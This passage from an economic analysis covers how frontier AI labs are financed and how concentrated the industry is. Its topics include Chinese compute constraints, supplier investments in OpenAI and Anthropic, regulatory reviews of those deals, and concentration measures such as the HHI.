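Money alone would not have closed that gap. At the American price of $50,000 to $70,000 per H100 installed, Horinger would have cost $4 billion to $6 billion. DeepSeek's October round could pay for about three such sites, assuming Huawei's equipment costs about as much for the same performance. But three sites would need about 315,000 910C chips, more than a third of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Electricity is less of a problem because China has plenty of it.

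Huawei can't easily make up the shortage. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, because it makes more chips and each one is faster. Huawei plans to improve its chips and connect far more of them into single systems, but export controls limit the most important ways it could do this. Somala and Bye therefore think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

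Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and here money does help. They will have access to foreign cloud capacity equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is 12 times the capacity of Horinger. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1 million H100s for a year would cost about $17.5 billion, so some Chinese companies have a lot of money to spend on compute.

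Money probably limited Zhipu and MiniMax more than chips did when they listed. Either listing raised only enough to rent 30,000 to 35,000 H100s for a year, with nothing left for staff, and far more capacity than that was available abroad. DeepSeek is now likely to be limited more by chips than by money, especially if renting abroad becomes harder. Parekh reports that in November the American government and AI labs moved to block three things Chinese labs had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese labs used as training data.

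A shortage of chips also slows research. In the equation from Tadepalli's paper, progress depends on research compute raised to the power 0.45. A lab with as many good researchers as an American competitor but a tenth of the research compute would therefore make progress about 35% as fast. Chinese labs have kept much closer than that suggests, probably because they don't have to discover everything themselves.

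### Why efficiency helps followers while leaders keep spending

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models' scores from many tests on one scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result costs $1 billion today and chip prices stay the same, then a year later it costs:

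$1 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $167 million

After two years, it costs $28 million. The same calculation works for shorter delays. The last column of the table assumes that the leader's spending triples each year, which is within the range of 2 to 3.5 times a year that Woodward and Rogoyski give for growth in the cost of staying at the leading edge.

| Time since the leader's $1 billion result | Cost of matching it | As a share of what the leader now spends |
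|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $639 million | 49% |
| 6 months | $408 million | 24% |
| 9 months | $261 million | 11% |
| 12 months | $167 million | 6% |

A follower that accepts a nine-month delay can therefore spend about a ninth as much as the leader. This fits the Chinese labs fairly well, although the calculation assumes they learn of each improvement sooner than they really do. Followers often save even more because they know which approaches worked and can skip many failed experiments. They can also train on the outputs of the leader's models, unless the leader stops them.

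But efficiency helps a lab much less if it wants to match the leader, because the leader has the better methods too. In this example, the leader spends $3 billion in the second year and gets a result that would have cost $18 billion with the first year's methods. A follower that wants the same result at the same time also needs about $3 billion.

Staying a fixed distance behind the leader also gets more expensive. Matching the leader's second-year result a year late would cost $500 million, three times as much as matching the first-year result. This is probably a large part of why DeepSeek needed $15 billion within two years of becoming famous for a $5.6 million training run.

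Leading labs can become more efficient and still spend more, as Anthropic did. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that many used far fewer. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million, with a full range of $120 million to $560 million. Such a run uses about 30 times as many operations as V3's.

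The $19 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026 could have paid for more than 80 runs of that size, so most of it must have gone to experiments, unreleased models and serving customers. A chart in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows that Anthropic's models have kept getting better at predicting text over the years. The experiments probably help explain both this improvement and the small final runs, since researchers need chips to find better training methods.

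The sixfold estimate may already be out of date. OpenAI has published figures for how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code, before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times faster. If better methods explain much of the change, followers would fall further behind while OpenAI keeps those methods secret, then catch up more cheaply once the methods spread.

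Leading labs keep spending because customers pay much more for the best model than for last year's. Followers can build a model as good as last year's best for a fraction of the original cost, but competition among them pushes the price down. DeepSeek's low prices leave it dependent on investors to fund its next model.

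## Cloud and chip companies that invest in their own customers

The American labs' largest suppliers are also among their largest investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft both supply and invest in Anthropic, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia do the same with OpenAI. Critics call this circular financing, because a lab can spend a supplier's investment on that supplier's own products.

### How the money goes round

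Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of shares in a lab that has no other money. The lab spends $2 billion on staff and $8 billion on the company's chips, which cost $5 billion to make.

| $ billion | Supplier's cash | Supplier's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares in the lab | −10 | A stake worth 10 |
| Sells chips to the lab | +8 | Revenue of 8 |
| Makes the chips | −5 | Costs of 5 |
| Total | −7 | A profit of 3 and a stake worth 10 |

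The supplier is $7 billion short of cash but reports a $3 billion profit. If another investor later values the lab 50% higher, the supplier can record a further $5 billion gain, again without receiving any cash.

Whether this is a problem depends on how much the lab earns from the chips. If it uses them to earn $12 billion from its own customers, it can pay for the next batch itself, and the supplier has only helped it buy sooner. That is ordinary vendor credit, like a car maker lending to people who buy its cars. But if the lab earns only $1 billion, it can't buy more chips until someone invests again. The supplier's sales then depend on its own willingness to invest, and it may build factories for demand that doesn't exist. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other telephone equipment makers lent billions to new phone companies. When many of those companies failed, the lenders lost both the loans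 and the customers.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to compare the cash a supplier has paid in with the amount the lab pays back, and to check who provides the difference. Announced investments are a poor guide because suppliers often attach conditions to much of the money.

| $ billion | Announced | Paid | Lab's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 13 | 11.9 by June 2026 | 250 |
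| Amazon in Anthropic | Up to 33 | 18 by June 2026 | At least 110 |
| Google in Anthropic, 2026 agreement | Up to 30 | 10 by June 2026 | At least 121.3 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | 50 | 15 in the first instalment | About 138 |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft now receives more from OpenAI in a year than it has invested in total. It had put $11.9 billion into OpenAI by June 2026, according to 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. In the 12 months to that date, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's own sales. Even if OpenAI had saved all of Microsoft's investment since 2019, the money would have covered only about half of that year's payments.

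The payments have since grown. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also $10 billion, so it owed Microsoft as much as all its customers paid and had to cover its other costs with money from investors. Amazon and Nvidia were two of the biggest recent investors, so this circular funding now involves several companies.

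According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, including 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. Microsoft and SoftBank together provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue that year, with $303 million from Microsoft and $867 million from SoftBank.

Microsoft also gives OpenAI some ordinary trade credit. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of payments at the year's average rate. Because those payments were rising, the typical unpaid bill was probably less than three months old, which isn't unusual between large companies.

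OpenAI once had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced that requirement with a right to match other suppliers' offers, and in October it gave up that right in return for OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI's restructuring that month left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, a share that later funding rounds have diluted. In April 2026 the companies revised their exclusivity terms again, allowing OpenAI to offer its models on other companies' platforms.

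Microsoft depends on OpenAI as well. 陆 estimates that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. This figure is rough because the total AI revenue, about $34 billion, is extrapolated from a run rate. But a company that gets anything like 70% of a fast-growing business from one customer would be badly hurt if that customer couldn't pay.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

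Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It paid $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 and $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Another $15 billion is available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under its agreements with Amazon.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, according to Zinner. It also offered to invest up to $20 billion more through 2030, depending on Anthropic's revenue and its computing agreements with other companies. That offer shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside Anthropic's stock listing. Some reports put Google's conditional funding at $30 billion, probably because they include the $10 billion it had already paid.

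Neither Amazon nor Google gets votes for its Anthropic shares. Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. The limit restricts Amazon's ownership much more than its profit, because Amazon keeps the part of its investment that it can't convert into shares as interest-free notes, whose value rises with the share price. Amazon's valuations of its notes and shares, given in *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), imply that its whole position is equivalent to about 3.5 billion ordinary shares, or nearly a fifth of Anthropic.

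Amazon valued this position at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is 13 times what Amazon had paid in by June and more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. The valuation is imprecise, since Anthropic's valuation of the notes on the same day was $15.7 billion lower than Amazon's.

Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stake have distorted its profits more than Anthropic's purchases have distorted its sales. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, or 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. Amazon reported net profit of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, helped by $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports another $16.8 billion of such gains in the first quarter. Investors who value Amazon by its headline profit could easily mistake a rise in Anthropic's valuation for growth in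 Amazon's own business.

Anthropic's purchases look like real demand, because its sales now exceed its entire compute bill. In early 2025, sales covered only about half of that bill, and investments from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic pay what it owed them.

In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included only "a portion" of the promised investment. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has since grown to $44.9 billion.

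### Nvidia's $100 billion and AMD's shares

The best-known example of circular financing, Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, never happened as announced. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had recently estimated that a gigawatt data centre included about $35 billion of Nvidia's products.

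OpenAI would therefore have had to find about $25 billion elsewhere for every $10 billion Nvidia invested, and also pay for the buildings and power. In effect, Nvidia would have given OpenAI a discount of nearly 30% in exchange for shares. But the agreement was only a letter of intent. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round, and in March Huang said the full $100 billion investment probably wouldn't happen.

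Amazon also attached conditions to the $50 billion it promised OpenAI in the same round. It would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion later if OpenAI met the conditions. In return, OpenAI agreed to spend much more than $50 billion with Amazon. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

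In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. It earns the right to buy them in stages, as it takes delivery of up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

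OpenAI could sell those shares to help pay for the chips, in which case AMD's shareholders would be subsidising AMD's customer. But this deal inflates AMD's sales less than an ordinary investment would, because accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a price cut, so AMD has to subtract their value from its revenue. AMD also gives up very little if OpenAI doesn't buy the chips.

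### The lease of Google's chips

A plan to borrow $36 billion to buy Google's TPU chips for Anthropic became public in May 2026. Lenders had not yet committed as of May 29, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026). The Paypers reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed the deal in June at about $35 billion.

The figures differ slightly because one portion of the debt shrank from $25 billion to $24 billion. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) lists the planned portions as $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion, a total of $35.5 billion. The final debt was $34.5 billion. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, put in another $0.8 billion and owns the special-purpose vehicle that borrowed the money.

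The vehicle owns the chips because nobody involved wanted to own them directly. Anthropic had no credit rating, and banks wouldn't lend it that much, according to The Decoder. Google was already spending record sums, and Broadcom didn't want to tie up its capital in chips it was selling.

Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt but would pay at most $29 billion. The table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and Broadcom arranged a sale of the racks. It excludes unpaid interest and anything the lenders might recover from Anthropic itself.

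| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | Guaranteed lenders lose | Other lenders lose | Atlas loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | 0 | 0 | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $18 billion | $12 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

Broadcom would bear most of a large loss. Its risk should stay below the worst case, since the lenders release the money gradually, Anthropic repays all of the guaranteed debt within five years, and chips lose their value over time rather than all at once. But if Anthropic couldn't pay, few other companies might well want chips at that point, so a low sale price is more likely in a default than at other times.

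The guarantee is large for Broadcom, which had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May. S&P, a credit-rating agency, expected it to weaken Broadcom's credit slightly, according to 张, in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. As recently as March, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had been wary of giving such guarantees. He reportedly changed his mind because Nvidia was already helping its customers pay.

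Some potential lenders couldn't see Anthropic's accounts before bidding. This mattered less to most of them because they were relying mainly on Broadcom's guarantee. Morgan Stanley advised Broadcom, arranged the deal and lent money to some of the investors, so it had several reasons to want the deal to go ahead.

Google is backing loans for data centres that Anthropic will use. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them, according to Epoch AI. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and provide them to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease. In exchange for its support there, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

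Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity this way through 2028, for customers that include Anthropic and OpenAI. 张 puts the potential chip purchases at $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first deal, its guarantees would total about $580 billion, although some would expire as the labs repaid their debts. Broadcom almost certainly can't support that much alone.

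Later deals may also cost more. In October Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10% to help finance $60 billion of TPUs, according to *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026). In the first deal, the lenders without a guarantee had accepted 8.5%.

### Paying rent with more debt

Broadcom has separately agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to another five-year lease of TPUs. This loan is closer to the invented example than anything else in Anthropic's accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that when the rent is due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note promising to pay later, so Broadcom never hands over cash.

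The notes normally charge 9% a year, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic used a note to pay $1 billion of rent and left it for five years, it would owe:

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Broadcom being both its supplier and its lender creates "potential conflicts of interest", according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). A lab in debt to its chip supplier may find it harder to negotiate prices or switch suppliers.

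Anthropic said it didn't expect to use the notes before its stock listing, and with about $250 billion in cash afterwards, it has little reason to borrow at 9%. The facility is more like insurance against a year of disappointing sales. If Anthropic started to rely on it, Broadcom would be supplying hardware in exchange for only promises to pay later, and its revenue from Anthropic would be much more suspect.

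### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered the companies to provide information, and its staff published a report a year later.

The staff found that the cloud companies received large stakes in the labs and, in some cases, a share of their revenue. They also received varying rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions, or to be the lab's exclusive partner for some purposes. The contracts required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services, which is circular financing. The cloud companies could also see sensitive technical and business information, such as how a model was developed or how well it was selling.

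The report warned that other AI developers might struggle to get chips and engineers, that the labs might find it expensive to change suppliers, and that the cloud companies might learn things about AI development that their competitors couldn't. It didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower question of whether each deal counted as a merger it could investigate. It took no further action on any of them.

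| Deal | Date of decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft's small stake gave it no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | The hiring counted as a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to matter much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
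| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control |

The Inflection case was the only one in which the CMA assessed whether a deal harmed competition. In the other four, it found that merger law didn't apply, so those decisions are little evidence of whether the partnerships are good for customers. The Amazon decision also rested on how small Anthropic was in Britain in 2024, and Anthropic's revenue is now far higher. The Inflection decision established that hiring a start-up's team and licensing its technology can count as a merger, so companies can't avoid British merger law just by not buying shares.

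American authorities have looked at similar hiring deals. The FTC asked Amazon about its deal with Adept in 2024, and in 2025 the Justice Department was reportedly examining Google's deal with Character.AI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency would look more closely at such deals. The FTC also opened a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses in late 2024, and was still questioning Microsoft's competitors in early 2026.

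The Justice Department came closest to breaking up a partnership. After a court ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, the department proposed in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would damage it and help Google's larger competitors. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, saying it could have unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

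### Do these deals keep labs independent?

Anthropic's objection is a good summary of the case for supplier investment. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic when it had little revenue and ordinary lenders would have turned it down. If regulators had banned such deals in 2023, Anthropic might have had to sell itself to one of the cloud companies, which would have left customers with fewer labs to choose from.

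Suppliers' motives can also protect a lab. A cloud company that lacks a leading model of its own wants several good labs to exist, so that no single lab can dictate terms. Nvidia wants many buyers for the same reason, which helps explain why it has funded labs as small as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines.

A lab that takes money from its suppliers may not stay independent. Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in Inflection in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. These investments also help cloud and chip companies whichever lab wins. Amazon, for example, owns large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells computing to both.

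The FTC's staff studied the partnerships when each lab relied on one or two cloud companies. Since then, both leading labs have found many more suppliers. OpenAI has about $300 billion of contracts with Oracle, more than it has with Microsoft, and it also has contracts with Amazon and others. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that it has also committed $11.6 billion to Akamai, a smaller cloud company. Any exclusive rights the original investors had didn't stop the labs from buying elsewhere once they were valuable enough to bargain.

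Microsoft accounted for about half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 and about 43% in the third quarter of 2026 ($10 billion of roughly $23.5 billion). That is a modest decline, given that OpenAI had been free to buy from any supplier for nearly a year. Data centres take time to build, so the share may fall further as Oracle and Amazon deliver the capacity OpenAI has ordered.

Anthropic's position is more balanced, but it can't easily reduce what it buys from its investors. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average a combined $34 billion or so a year, according to Sean. That is half of its current annual revenue, so if revenue halved, it would owe all of it to those three companies. The FTC worried that labs had to spend much of an investment on purchases from the investor. By 2026 the minimum payments were several times larger than the investments.

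Using several suppliers can also hide dependence on one technology. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and its separate $125.2 billion lease of Google-designed chips (TPUs) add up to $246.5 billion, more than a quarter of its total commitments. If TPUs fell behind Nvidia's chips, Anthropic would still have to pay for them.

The labs also rely on these companies to reach customers. Cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A business that already buys cloud services from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill, which makes selling easier for Anthropic. But Anthropic then reaches many of its customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell models that compete with Claude.

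Anthropic's bargaining power varies by supplier. Its yearly commitment to each supplier equals only about 4% of revenue at Alphabet and 2% at Microsoft, so either could lose Anthropic's business without much trouble. The share is 39% at Akamai and 63% at SpaceX, the suppliers Anthropic needs least.

Supplier support is also least reliable when a lab is in difficulty. Google can postpone the part of its financing that depends on Anthropic's revenue targets. Amazon will provide its next $5 billion only after Anthropic takes on more of Amazon's computing capacity. The interest rate on new Broadcom notes rises from 9% to 13% during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic defaults on the lease, it can make only limited use of the notes to cover what it owes.

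## How concentrated the industry is, and how much of that capital explains

OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest public models, but Alphabet and Meta spend more than either. The table shows each lab's money alongside its models' standing in late 2026.

| Lab | Main source of money | Latest yearly spending | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, then customers | About $80 billion: all spending, 2026 forecast | Among the best |
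| Anthropic | Customers | About $70 billion: operating costs at the third-quarter pace | Among the best |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | $195–205 billion: Alphabet's total capex, 2026 plan | Among the most capable |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's profits | $135–145 billion: Meta's total capex, 2026 plan | First model that Meta calls "frontier", October 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX's share sales and loans, rent from other labs | About $40 billion: AI capex, first nine months of 2026 | Behind the leaders |
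| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund, now investors | Not published; raised about $15 billion in October | Some months behind |
| Moonshot | Investors | Not published | Best open-weight model, below the leaders |
| Mistral | Investors, some of them public funds | Not published; about $6.8 billion raised in total | Well behind |
| Thinking Machines | Investors, including Nvidia | Not published; just over $2 billion raised | Well behind |
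| SSI | Investors, including Nvidia | Not published; $7–12 billion raised | Unknown |

The spending figures measure different things, and those for Alphabet and Meta cover far more than AI models. Even so, the gap between the first five labs and the rest is wide. Among the first five, the biggest spenders don't have the best models. Capital might therefore explain which labs can compete at the frontier, but not which one leads.

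### Why a bigger market may not hold more labs

A lab has to pay for research and training before it sells anything, and it can't recover that money by closing down. Economists call this a sunk cost. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so the average cost per customer falls as a lab gains customers.

Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, gives a formula for how many firms can survive under these conditions. He was writing about genetically modified crops, another business with heavy research costs and a handful of large companies. If every firm pays the same fixed sum to enter and they all sell the same product, then:

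number of firms = √(customers' total spending ÷ cost of entry)

The formula has a square root because each new firm lowers the others' profits in two ways, by taking some of their sales and by pushing down prices. With ten equal firms, each gets a tenth of the sales and keeps a tenth of that revenue after the cost of serving customers. In a $100 billion market, each firm therefore earns $1 billion, just enough to cover an entry cost of $1 billion. A $400 billion market with the same entry cost has room for 20 firms.

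Customers now spend perhaps $120 billion a year on frontier models, slightly more than the combined third-quarter pace of OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a lab must spend $30 billion a year on research to stay competitive, which is between what those two companies were spending early in 2026. The formula then gives:

√(120 ÷ 30) = 2 firms

This formula is only a rough guide. It implies that two equal firms would each keep half their revenue after paying to serve customers, but OpenAI kept 39% in the first quarter and Anthropic about 85% in the first half. Labs also sell somewhat different products, which leaves room for more of them. But the formula assumes fairly mild competition. If firms with identical products kept undercutting each other, prices would fall to the cost of serving customers, no firm would recover its research costs, and only one could survive.

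A larger problem is that the formula treats the cost of entry as fixed, when labs choose how much to spend. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton examined industries where firms can win customers by spending more on advertising or research. He called this spending an "endogenous" sunk cost, meaning that competition determines how large it is.

Suppose ten labs split a $100 billion market equally. Each earns a 10% margin before research costs, or $1 billion, and spends all of it on research, so it breaks even. One lab then raises its research budget to $10 billion, builds a better model, and wins 40% of all sales at a 30% margin. It earns $12 billion, or $2 billion after paying for the research. The other nine now have sales of about $6.7 billion each. At a 10% margin they earn $0.67 billion, which no longer covers their research, so they must spend more on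 it or leave the market.

In a $10 billion market, the same gamble would bring in $1.2 billion and lose almost $9 billion, so nobody would try it. A bigger market makes it worthwhile to spend more, and the extra spending keeps out new firms that the growth would otherwise have made room for. Sutton's theory therefore predicts that a few large firms will keep a substantial share however big the market gets. It predicts a minimum level of concentration but not an exact number of firms.

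Evidence from other industries mostly supports Sutton. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that minimum concentration was higher where firms competed through this kind of spending, and fell more slowly as markets grew. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* compares types of shop in Chile. Among those less likely to spend this way, concentration was lower in larger markets, but supermarkets, which presumably advertise more, were about as concentrated in large markets as in small ones.

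### One lab, a few or many?

Economists who study AI disagree about how concentrated the industry will become. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out that the cost of a frontier model is rising fast, so a market of any given size can support fewer labs over time. But the market is growing too, and they couldn't tell which would grow faster. If costs outpace revenue, they predict fewer labs, and possibly only one.

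They also considered whether the market might "tip" to one company, as internet search did. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Habit matters more, since people tend to keep using the product they know. The greatest risk they identified is that a lab with a better model could use it to develop the next one faster and pull further ahead each time.

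An earlier version of the paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), predicted very few leaders with intense competition behind them, which describes 2026 well. It also noted that a single producer would in principle be cheapest, because several labs training similar models duplicate each other's costs. But that producer could then charge what it liked.

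Goldstein and Salib (2026) are much less worried in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. They accept that only a few labs can afford to make the best model at any moment, but expect efficiency gains to let many others match it about six months later at a fraction of the cost. They also argue that labs now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. If so, a lab with more users doesn't gain a decisive advantage from their data.

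This disagreement is partly about what counts as the market. If a six-month-old model is a good substitute for the newest one, there are many competitors and prices should fall close to cost. Anthropic's high margins in the first half of 2026 suggest that an older model isn't yet a good substitute for many customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut prices since, so Goldstein and Salib may still turn out to be right.

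### Counting models

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the usual way to put a number on concentration. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

Squaring the market shares gives large firms more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, here 3.3. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 3,400. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

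Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the industry, from models back to chips and the materials in them, using data available in July 2026.

| What Akimitsu measured | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | – | About 490 |
| Frontier models released in 2026 up to July, by country | – | About 5,539 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | About 1,150 |
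| Cloud computing, 2025 | 63% for the top three companies | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, 2025 | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 90% | 8,100 |

An index of 490 is equivalent to 20 equal-sized developers, so model development looks very competitive. Measured by country, however, two players appear to dominate. The country figure for 2026 is provisional because it covers only 23 models, so a single release changes a country's share by more than four percentage points. The 2025 figures are firmer. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives an index slightly over 4,000, still more than twice the threshold for high concentration.

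The figure of 490 is a poor measure of the leading labs' weight, because it counts every release equally. A lab that released three models in 2025 had a share of 1.8%, regardless of how many people used them. A leading lab could lower its measured share by releasing fewer, better models. The sample also includes many models that aren't comparable to the best from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Measuring revenue, use and computing power

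Measuring concentration by revenue gives a very different result. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two sellers, their third-quarter revenues of $17 billion and $10 billion would give them shares of 63% and 37%, and the index would be about 5,300.

OpenAI and Anthropic aren't the only sellers, but Alphabet doesn't publish what it earns from Gemini, so nobody can calculate the index exactly. For it to fall below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, all other developers together would need to have earned more than about $19 billion from models in the quarter, with each earning only a small part of it. That is almost twice OpenAI's revenue and seems unlikely, so the market for frontier models is probably highly concentrated by revenue. Anthropic's share is somewhat inflated, though, because the two labs count cloud sales differently.

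Revenue was already concentrated in 2023, when a different company led. Korinek and Vipra reported that OpenAI received 39% of that year's spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30%, and Google 7%. Microsoft was selling products based on OpenAI's models.

How concentrated usage looks depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, no company had as much as a fifth of the traffic in July, and Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of it. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to shop around, and its figures leave out ChatGPT and everyone who buys directly from a lab. Among consumers, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, and Grok has about 117 million monthly users. The companies count users over different periods, so reliable shares can't be calculated from these numbers,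 but ChatGPT and Gemini are clearly far ahead of Grok.

Computing power was less concentrated than revenue, at least at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. From the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, Epoch estimated that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but installing chips takes time, so probably only 12 million to 16 million were running. OpenAI's share of those would be 11% to 14%.

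The five richest labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller labs' models, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, scientific software and much else. A new competitor could therefore find chips that the leaders didn't control, if it could outbid whoever was using them.

That may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total, and both were adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their share after two and a half years would be:

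20% × (4 ÷ 3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

After five years it would be more than 80%. Epoch AI doesn't treat this as a forecast, because the two labs would have to slow down as they ran out of other people's chips to rent. But in a market that concentrated, a new lab would need the leaders or their suppliers to give up capacity, and money alone might not persuade them.

### Explanations other than money

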